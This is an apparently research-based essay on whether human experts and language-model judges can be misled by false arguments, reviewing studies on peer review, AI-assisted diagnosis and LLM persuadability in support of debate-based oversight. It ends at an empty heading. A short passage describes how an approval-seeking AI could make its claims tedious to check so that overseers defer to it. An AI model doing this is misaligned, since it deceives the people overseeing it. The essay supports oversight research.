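*Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (Laughlin and Ellis, 1986) sets out four conditions for a correct answer to be demonstrable to a group. The members must share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem within it. Those who cannot find the answer must know enough to recognise it when someone shows them. The person who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to show the others that it is correct.

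As these conditions weaken, a member with the correct answer is less likely to persuade the group. Laughlin found that on vocabulary and general knowledge questions, a correct member usually needed the support of a second. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia cannot prove it with an argument. On matters of opinion or taste, groups tend to go with the majority.

Recognising a correct answer may be the hardest condition for a judge of advanced AI to meet. Paul and Linda's puzzle takes two short steps, which anyone can hold in mind. But a proof that mathematicians can fully demonstrate to each other can be indistinguishable from nonsense to everyone else. An expert could have demonstrated many of the correct answers in Jones and colleagues' experiments, yet an AI advisor talked many confident participants out of them.

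The quality of the false arguments may matter too. In the puzzle experiments, the case for the wrong answer came from researchers or from group members who believed it, and none of them had trained to win arguments. Nobody knows how often a skilled AI persuader could talk people out of the correct answer to Paul and Linda's puzzle once they understood why it was correct.

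## How experts are misled in their own fields

Judges of advanced AI will rarely get questions as simple as the one about Paul and Linda. Most hard questions require knowledge of the subject. In the persuasion experiments, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable were no harder to mislead, but a self-rating is different from a degree or a career in the subject. A better test is to show something false or empty to people trained in the subject, and ideally to novices as well.

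Experts can also accept a falsehood without anyone persuading them of it. Two scientists might recommend publishing the same flawed paper for different reasons. One reads it closely and finds the argument convincing. The other skims it, recognises the authors' names and assumes the methods are fine. A longer deadline or a checklist might help the second scientist but not the first. An opponent who pointed out the flaw could help both, if they recognised it as a flaw.

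### Irrelevant brain science

Some of the best evidence that training helps comes from *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, in which Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychology findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who knows less. The bad one was that people make more mistakes about others' knowledge than about their own, which only restates the finding. Some versions of each explanation had an extra sentence that mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry but explained nothing.

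All the groups preferred good explanations to bad ones, but the extra sentence affected them differently.

| Group | People | Effect of the irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 81 | Raised ratings of bad explanations |
| Students in a cognitive neuroscience class | 22 | Raised ratings of bad explanations |
| Neuroscience experts | 48 | Did not raise ratings of bad explanations, and lowered ratings of good ones |

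So the experts saw through the padding, while students who were taking a course in the subject did not.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test online with 430 people at six levels of expertise. People at the lowest level had no high school diploma, and the top two levels included 84 people with a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased.

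However, Väth and colleagues did not find that experts were better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20. Some experts with years in academia gave a 2 or a 3 to an explanation that only repeated the result. Expertise therefore made people less likely to be impressed by the wrong thing, but did not measurably improve their judgement of the explanation itself.

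This second result may be too pessimistic. Väth and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor in which experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap. The online test had few experts, and ratings varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and bad explanations, so it could easily have missed a real difference between experts and novices.

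### Meaningless equations

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports a similar experiment with mathematics. Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers and one on the job prospects of former prisoners. He added a sentence to one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence came from an unrelated paper about reaction times and contained an equation that made no sense in its new context. Participants rated the quality of each study's research from 0 to 100.

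| Field of degree | People | Average bonus for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 points |

The bonus was statistically significant only in the last two groups. Both papers were closer to social science than to physics or engineering, so many of the people most impressed by the equation were probably more familiar with the topics, but they lacked the knowledge to judge the one sentence that was wrong. Practice at reading research did not protect readers either. Those who had read over 100 reports gave the equation at least as big a bonus as those who had read 10 to 100.

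Eriksson warns that something other than mathematical training could explain the difference, because people who choose a science degree differ from others in many ways. His participants were online workers paid 50 cents for a five-minute task, and only 12% had a doctorate.

The experts in both lines of research had an easy job because they could dismiss the added sentence as soon as they understood it, and nobody had designed it to fool people who knew the field. A persuader trying to mislead neuroscientists would choose a false claim that they might find plausible.

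Two hoaxes are often used to make the same point. In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal got a deliberately nonsensical paper into the journal *Social Text*, and in the early 1970s an actor playing "Dr Fox" impressed an audience of professionals with an empty lecture. Neither hoax had a comparison group, so they are only illustrations.

### Knowing things that do not exist

An expert who meets an unfamiliar claim needs to notice that it is unfamiliar. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) tested whether people notice this by asking how much they knew about various terms, some of them invented. People who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In a second study, people who thought they knew a lot about a subject such as biology tended to claim knowledge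 of invented terms in that subject specifically.

The blog post *Overclaiming* (2015) describes an experiment in which researchers made some people feel more knowledgeable about geography by giving them an easy quiz. The quiz didn't teach them any more geography, but they were more likely than people who took a hard quiz to say they were familiar with places that don't exist.

These results help explain why self-rated expertise gave people no protection in the experiments with AI advisors and false headlines. Someone who wrongly feels they recognise an invented term has no reason to look it up, and a persuader could encourage the mistake by starting with a few points the listener actually knows. But the results don't show that professionals are easy to persuade, because the participants were members of the public who considered themselves experts, and nobody tried to convince them of anything.

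### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical journals ask researchers to review papers in their own field before publication, so peer review is a natural test of expert judgement. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of these weaknesses. No reviewer found more than five, according to the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*.

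Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, they found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about three in ten. Some reviewers received training between papers, either face to face or with a self-taught package, but the training made little difference.

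The other six or so errors did not necessarily fool the reviewers, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, one scientist who had unknowingly taken part in a planted-error test at the *BMJ* recalled telling the editors that the paper had several fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look for more if they wanted a fuller report. This reviewer would have been credited with finding only three errors, despite judging the paper correctly.

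In the study by Schroter and colleagues, the error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, which can make a useless treatment look effective. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. The second group can't have failed to mention it because they had already found enough to reject the paper, so most of them either missed a serious flaw or did not think it worth mentioning.

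We can't tell from these trials whether the reviewers missed errors because the paper was convincing or because they read it too quickly. Nobody timed them or asked what they thought of the passages containing the errors. Inattention is the simpler explanation, because the researchers inserted the errors without rewriting the rest of the paper to hide them or to argue that they did not matter. The trials also had no group of novices, so we don't know how many errors a first-year student would have found.

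Godlee and colleagues found one sign that knowing who wrote a paper can affect a reviewer's verdict. Reviewers who couldn't see the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (95% interval 0.3 to 1.0), although they found about as many weaknesses as other reviewers.

### Which reviewers do better

Studies of peer reviewers give little reason to think that an overseer would get better judges by choosing senior people. In a study reported in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, van Rooyen and colleagues had editors and authors assess 286 pairs of reviews. Neither a reviewer's academic position nor having a doctorate had a detectable effect on quality. Older reviewers did worse, and those with training in epidemiology or statistics did slightly better, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

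*The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) examined 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers at another journal. Academic rank again did not predict review quality, and neither did formal training in statistics. Both studies measured quality by other people's opinions of the reviews, and those opinions may favor a thorough and polite report over one that finds a paper's fatal flaw.

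Giving reviewers a better way to check papers may help more than choosing more senior reviewers. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers used an online tool that took them through the items a report of a randomised trial should include. They spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. This is a narrower task than finding a false claim, because a paper can report every required item and still be wrong. But a judge also needs to notice what a persuader has left out in order to draw the right conclusion from it, and the tool helped people with little experience notice omissions.

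The journalist John Bohannon's 2013 test is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. He sent versions of a fake paper with deliberate scientific flaws to 304 open-access journals. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) reports that 157 accepted it and 98 rejected it. Most of the other journals had been abandoned, and the rest had not decided.

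Bohannon did not send the paper to traditional subscription journals, and he agreed with Retraction Watch that the lack of a control group was a limitation. His results are also hard to interpret as a test of experts. Many open-access journals earn a fee for each paper they publish, which may lead them to accept papers that have not persuaded anyone, and if an editor accepts a paper without sending it to a reviewer, no expert has judged it.

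### Mathematicians and short proofs

An author's reputation can make an argument more persuasive even to research mathematicians, who should be the hardest experts to mislead in their own field because they can check every step of a proof. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) gave arguments to undergraduates and research mathematicians, sometimes anonymously and sometimes with the name of an eminent mathematician. In some situations, both groups found the argument more persuasive with the name.

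One of the arguments gave reasons to expect a million sevens in a row somewhere in the digits of pi, but did not prove it. When an argument leaves room for doubt, it is sensible to consider the reputation of the person making it, since a leading mathematician is less likely than a stranger to have overlooked a problem. But relying on reputation could mislead someone judging an AI system that earned its reputation on easier questions.

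Mathematicians can also check the same proof and disagree about whether it is valid. For *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after reading an objection raised by other mathematicians.

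That is a problem for debate, which relies on objections to change a judge's mind. But the split between pure and applied mathematicians suggests that they had different standards for what a proof may leave out, and that few had simply overlooked a mistake. A debater can't win such a dispute by pointing to a fact, so the judge needs to know which standard to apply before the debate starts.

### Wrong advice from a machine

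Clinicians are good subjects for studying how experts respond to AI advice, because experimenters know the correct diagnosis and can deliberately make the advice wrong. "Automation bias" is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

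| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Truth advantage (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.5 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6.1 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 27.8 points |

The last column counts every mistake after a wrong suggestion as following it. Some radiologists may have chosen a different wrong rating, so the true advantage could be larger. Still, the inexperienced group's results look much like those of people who copy the suggestion about 80% of the time, whether or not it is right.

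This result is the clearest sign in any of these studies that the truth advantage grows with expertise. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so an evaluation that used only correct advice would have missed the difference. Yet even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The groups were small. The radiologists also did not rate the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of those mistakes they would have made anyway.

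The radiologists had the image and the training to read it, but many seem to have deferred to the machine's wrong rating, even though it came with no argument. An AI system could benefit from such deference without any persuasive skill.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI advice made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without it. It also reports that trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often than their seniors did.

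Clinicians resisted wrong advice much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI system that helps pathologists interpret lung tissue. The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the wrong prediction in only 12 of those. These mistakes were the system's own and occurred about 2% of the time, whereas Dratsch and colleagues had made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Some may also have been obvious to a pathologist. Averages from trials like this one are reassuring about ordinary use, but they don't show what would happen if someone chose the errors.

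### Advice with reasons attached

The newest trials come closer to testing persuasion because language models can give reasons for their advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI. The others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

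| Form of advice | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. For the ranked list, the table counts only agreement with the first diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two forms of advice had no statistically significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's mistakes.

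The table supports that conclusion only when the comparison is with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They gained mainly by following correct diagnoses more often. Even when the reasoning for a correct diagnosis was wrong, they followed the diagnosis 94% of the time. If they had checked the reasoning carefully, bad reasoning should have made them more hesitant.

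The comparison is also rough. The model misdiagnosed only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the form of advice, and not always the same ones. When Spitzer and colleagues analyzed only the cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

Specialists working on cases in their own subfield also benefited from step-by-step reasoning. But the published comparison of generalists and specialists covers only overall accuracy, so it does not show whether specialists were better at rejecting wrong advice.

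### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A citation should be better than an explanation because the expert can check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians who worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer and could then change their own.

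Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The next table covers only the cases where the physician and the system disagreed and one of them was right.

| Physician's view of the citations | Correct advice changed a wrong answer | Wrong advice changed a right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the advice | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) | 12 points |
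| None supports the advice | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) | 26 points |
| All cases | 64% (110 of 171) | 35% (17 of 48) | 29 points |

Checking the citations helped. The physicians found a supporting passage for 71% of the correct advice in these cases but only 48% of the wrong advice. This gap is why the overall difference is larger than in either of the rows above it. But once they thought a passage supported the system's answer, they usually accepted it, even if it contradicted their own correct answer.

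Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question. No passage could truly have supported a wrong answer. The physicians had the text in front of them, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and were misled by checking it rather than by failing to check.

Only 23 decisions involved wrong advice with an apparently supportive citation, so the 65% figure could be well off. The researchers also did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician who already found the system's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the text, in which case the rating was partly a result of persuasion. And the physicians weren't allowed to consult other sources, which might have exposed some of the errors.

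### When expert judgement adds nothing

The physicians in this experiment were no more accurate with the system's help than the system was alone. The same was true of the radiologists who used GPT-4. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two other randomised trials in which physicians working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone (Goh et al., 2025; Everett et al., 2026).

In these two studies, a clinician who accepted every answer, as in the OpenTrust procedure, would on average have done at least as well as the experts who used their own judgement. The experts rejected some wrong advice, but they also rejected enough correct advice to cancel out the gain.

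A trial that reports only average accuracy would not show how often experts reject wrong advice, which is the rate that would matter if a system began to give wrong answers deliberately.

### Persuasion and failure to check

These studies test several ways experts can go wrong, but none had a skilled persuader argue with experts about their own field, defending true claims to some and false claims to others.

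| Evidence | Why experts accepted something false or empty | Did anyone try to persuade them of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant neuroscience and equations | Admiration for technical detail they could not evaluate | No, the researchers added a sentence |
| Planted errors in papers | Probably inattention or lack of time | No, the errors were there for reviewers to find |
| Bohannon's fake paper | Often little or no review | He submitted it as genuine, but wanted to see whether journals would catch it |
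| Famous names on mathematical arguments | Deference to the author | Partly, since the arguments were meant to convince |
| Wrong mammogram ratings | Deference to a machine | No, the suggestions came without reasons |
| Language-model advice with reasons or citations | Deference, or reasons that seemed good | Not deliberately, since the models made honest mistakes |

These results could understate how well experts judge. A reviewer who misses a flaw while skimming might spot it at once if an opponent pointed to the right paragraph, and debate is meant to supply such an opponent. The results could also overstate experts' ability, because the false material was seldom designed to withstand scrutiny. Experts easily rejected the meaningless equation, but a skilled persuader would have used a plausible one.

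In some trials, researchers have deliberately given clinicians wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Training may not be enough to prevent this either. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate even though they had been trained to use AI.

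A persuader may be able to convince experts and discourage them from checking at the same time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. A system trained to win approval could exploit this by making its claims tedious to check, for example by citing long documents that are relevant but do not settle the point. An expert with unlimited time might see through all of these claims, but an overseer reviewing hundreds of answers would have to take most of them on trust.

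Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would help separate the two problems. Experts would receive correct and wrong answers, each paired with evidence that supports the answer, contradicts it, or is merely on the same topic, or with no citation. If experts accepted wrong answers equally often whatever the evidence, they would be deferring to the machine. If they accepted wrong answers more often when the evidence was on topic but inconclusive, the appearance of proof would be persuading them.

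## Whether larger language models are harder to persuade of falsehoods

Researchers can show the same argument to a small language model and a large one, or to one model with its reasoning switched on and then off. Experiments on people can't vary a judge's competence alone, because a senior radiologist, for example, differs from a junior one in many other ways. Results from models also bear directly on oversight, since a developer may want to use a trusted model as the judge.

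A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training, so a "7B" model has seven billion. As a measure of capability, size, like a benchmark score, does not separate knowledge from reasoning ability.

### Counting changed answers

In most of these experiments, a model answers a question that has a known answer, the researchers present a case for a wrong answer, and then they ask the question again. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, used multiple-choice questions from a test of academic and professional knowledge. When a model answered a question correctly, it then received three messages in a row arguing for the same wrong option. Another language model had written the messages in advance, so every model received the same ones.

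The usual result is a flip rate:

Flip rate = right answers that became wrong after the argument / answers that were right at first

The bottom half of the fraction matters. Suppose researchers put 100 questions to two invented models.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the argument | 90 | 40 |
| Right before, wrong after | 27 | 20 |
| Flip rate | 30% | 50% |
| Lost answers as a share of all 100 questions | 27% | 20% |

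The smaller model gave up half of its correct answers, but dividing the number it gave up by all 100 questions makes it look harder to persuade, because it had fewer correct answers to lose. Counting every changed answer would be worse, since a model that switched from a wrong answer to the right one would be counted as fooled.

Even a properly calculated flip rate can overstate persuasion, because models sometimes change their answers without seeing an argument. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models acting as judges saw one another's verdicts, and 96% of the changes went towards the majority. But most of the changing also happened when the models reconsidered their verdicts without seeing the others'. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that a wrong answer attributed to nobody overturned 52 to 70% of correct answers, even ones in which the model had been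 over 99% confident. The best remedy is a control like the one in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, where Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed each conversation with the user's objection deleted and subtracted the changes that happened anyway.

### Results by model size

The claim that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade is often traced to *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025). In that study, seven models in ten configurations tried to talk one another out of correct answers to general knowledge questions. Weaker models gave way more often, whoever was persuading them, while the persuader's ability made much less difference. Some models had a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Switching it on lowered the flip rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, and by 10.4 points when the persuader's message included its own reasoning.

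Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on a mathematics benchmark, though, not by their size. Size is easier to isolate within a single family, and there the results are messier. Roy's master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), compared four models from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family, from 1.8B to 14B parameters. The models played human characters responding to propagandistic statements. Roy measured how far their spread of answers shifted in any direction, which is not a flip rate. The mid-sized models shifted most, and the 14B model hardly shifted.

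In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found that larger models were worse at keeping their correct answers under persuasion. They subjected six models, including the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5, to four rounds of persuasion and scored each from 0 to 100, where 100 means the model lost no correct answers.

| Questions | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 57.9 | 60.7 |
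| Medical research | 28.8 | 17.2 |
| Whether a post is hateful | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| Average | 49.3 | 32.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that training methods matter more than size. But they calculated flip rates as a share of all questions, which makes a model that starts with fewer right answers look harder to persuade. That could explain the medical result. If the 72B model began with every answer right and the 7B model with 86% right, both would have flipped the same share of their initially right answers. It can't plausibly explain the result for hateful posts, because the 7B model would have had to start with fewer than half of the yes-or-no questions right.

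The reversal is probably real, but four-fifths of it comes from a question people disagree on. On general facts, the two models scored nearly the same. In the same study, a 70B model from Meta's Llama family scored 21.7 on average and a 3B one scored 3.5, so the larger Llama was harder to persuade.

The widest comparison by size found no relationship between a model's size and how easily it was persuaded of falsehoods. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models. After a model had answered correctly, they told it that several other models agreed on the same wrong answer. On general knowledge questions, the models switched to the group's answer 22.8% of the time on average, but individual models ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. The number of parameters a model uses at a time did not predict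 how often it switched (a correlation of 0.01), but models that were more accurate when answering alone tended to switch less (−0.64). All 23 models had between 14B and 70B parameters in total, so this result doesn't show that a 3B model is as hard to persuade as a frontier one.

*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, an announcement from University of Arizona News, describes a test of seven older models, since published in *Scientific Reports*. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the OpenAI models, was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation in a conversation full of repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. When the prompts became more argumentative, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked as the most persuadable, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret. Its ranking is therefore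 poor evidence that reasoning makes models easier to persuade. Some models also accepted a false statement at one point in the conversation and rejected it at another, so the result of a single check at the end would depend on when the conversation stopped.

### Two advocates and a hard case

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models as legal decision tools on 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, choosing cases in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for both parties. Each model judge received the facts and one argument per side, written by different advocates, and named the party that should win.

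These cases have no accepted right answer, so Suttle and Lillis could not count errors. Instead, they measured how much the verdict depended on who had written the arguments. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each should win about half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference. The quality of advocacy influenced all 20 judge set-ups. Depending on the judge, the more successful advocate in a pairing won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, and the strongest advocate won between 63% and 90% of the time against the weakest.

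Larger models were only sometimes less affected, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model set to minimal reasoning, seemed the least affected. Suttle and Lillis explain why with two further tests. They swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, which should make no difference in law. They also had each model decide the case without any arguments, then gave it a one-sided argument for the opposite result.

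| Judge | Average win rate of the better advocate | Verdict changed when the order was swapped | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (large) | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-5-nano (small) | 59% | 58% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (large) | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 67% | 22% | 44% |

The columns after the first show that GPT-5.1 mostly kept to its own view, while GPT-5-nano gave way to almost any argument it heard alone, although the two look equally independent in the first column. When GPT-5-nano heard two arguments, it seems to have been unable to tell which was better, so neither advocate gained much. Some of its changes of verdict were also noise, since it gave its usual verdict only 72% of the time when it heard no arguments.

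A developer who tested a judge only in the two-sided setting could therefore think its view was well founded when it was picking a side almost at random.

In the one-sided test, the large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed their verdicts in 7 to 19% of trials. The small and open-weight models, apart from Claude Haiku, changed theirs in 70 to 93%. Size alone doesn't account for the difference, because the open-weight group included DeepSeek models that Suttle and Lillis class as large.

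It is also unclear whether the judges were responding to good legal arguments. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates to compare the same arguments in pairs. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Neither ranked GPT-4o's arguments last, although the model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate.

### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Huang and Zhang tested eleven frontier models on moral dilemmas, using two main kinds of pressure. The user either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the model's answer without offering another. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.01).

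GPT-5-mini, for example, moved by 38 points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion but by only 5 when the user mildly disputed its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22 points, respectively. Which model is easier to sway therefore depends on the kind of pressure tested, and two studies could correctly report opposite results.

Developers also train models to be agreeable, and larger or newer models may have had more of this training. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why the bigger Qwen model gave way more often. Tan and colleagues found that newer versions of three open model families were easier to mislead than the versions they replaced. On safety questions, where the correct option is the safe one, the flip rate rose from 44% to 75% between Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, and from 81% to 94% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

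The legal study gives more direct evidence of agreeableness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of trials when it saw the opposing argument by itself. When the same argument came as a user's reply to the verdict it had just given, the model changed its verdict in 55%. GPT-5.1 became slightly less likely to change in that situation, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro barely differed. This suggests that how a company trains its models matters a great deal, although none of these studies compared the same model before and after the training in question.

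The best-supported explanation is that models are harder to persuade when they know the answer. Hussain and Nielbo found that, across 57 subjects, the better the models did on a subject when answering alone, the less often they gave in on it (a correlation of −0.92). They also separated answers the models seemed to know from probable guesses by testing whether the models kept each answer when one other model disagreed. When the whole group then disagreed, the models gave up 15% of the answers they had kept and 73% of the rest.

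Other studies found similar results. All seven models in the Arizona study were easier to mislead about obscure topics. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models that initially expressed more uncertainty were more likely to change their answers later. Similarly, people who were unsure had almost no truth advantage in Jones and colleagues' experiments with AI advisors.

Knowledge also helps explain why the results by size differ. A larger model should resist falsehoods better only on subjects where its size gives it more knowledge. This would explain why accuracy predicted resistance among the 23 open models when size did not, though it fits less well with the near tie between the two Qwen models on general facts. It explains little about the results on hateful posts, where knowledge is of limited use and agreeableness seems the more likely cause.

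### What resistance costs

Tan and colleagues ran their experiment in both directions, because a model that never changes its answer can't be corrected. When a model started out wrong, the three messages argued for the right answer.

| Model | Questions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Knowledge | 85% | 51% | 34 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Knowledge | 96% | 71% | 25 points |
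| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 99% | 97% | 2 points |
| GPT-4o | Safety | 26% | 12% | 14 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | Safety | 64% | 24% | 39 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety | 72% | 94% | −23 points |

(Gaps calculated before rounding.)

On knowledge questions, the gap was largest for the strongest model. Llama 3.1 8B accepted nearly everything, so its 99% rate of accepting corrections is not evidence of its judgement. GPT-4o was more selective but still abandoned half of its right answers. On safety questions, it resisted changing its answers so strongly that the smaller GPT-4o-mini had the wider gap.

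These gaps are an imperfect measure of a truth advantage, because they partly reflect the model's prior knowledge rather than how well it judged the messages. A model is shown true arguments only on questions it got wrong. It was usually less confident on those questions, so it would probably have been easier to persuade in either direction.

Tan and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of message supports this. For the two OpenAI models, merely repeating the answer corrected 78% of wrong answers and overturned 32% of right ones. Messages that cited evidence corrected 86% and overturned 41%. Citing evidence thus raised both rates by about the same amount and did not widen the gap between them. For the open models, repetition worked about as well as any argument.

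Some evidence suggests that models respond to the quality of an argument. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models were less likely to accept a counterargument when their first answer was right, and the rebuttals that persuaded them were better reasoned on average. However, another language model scored the reasoning, and it may have shared the weaknesses of the models being persuaded. More worryingly, Zhao and colleagues found that adding a persuader's reasoning to its message raised its success rate from 46% to 66%, but adding meaningless filler of the same length instead raised it to 62%.

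Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that asked for an immediate answer, including one written for this purpose, to see whether any would make models resist a mistaken group without ignoring a correct one. Every prompt that clearly improved resistance also made the models less likely to accept corrections. The strongest raised the share of right answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points and lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected by 15.3 points.

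They argue that a confident group looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so an instruction can only increase or decrease how much a model trusts other people's answers. A single dissenter who gave the right answer did help, reducing conformity by 7.5 points on general knowledge questions and 16 points on questions about obscure facts. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer made almost no difference. This is mildly encouraging for debate, if the honest side can find the right answer and state it.

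Training can do better than prompting. After Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist false arguments, it abandoned fewer than 1% of its right answers on safety questions but accepted only about 1% of corrections. When they trained it on examples of both resisting and giving way, it abandoned 14% of its right answers and accepted 70% of corrections. On knowledge questions, the same balanced training widened the gap between these two rates from 2 points to 16, while the model's accuracy before any argument stayed at about 37%.

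So a model can become more selective without becoming larger or learning more about the subject. It is uncertain how far this selectivity would extend to other kinds of persuasion, because the test messages came from the same source as the training messages and used the same persuasive techniques. A persuader that was also being trained would search for different techniques.

### Working the answer out again

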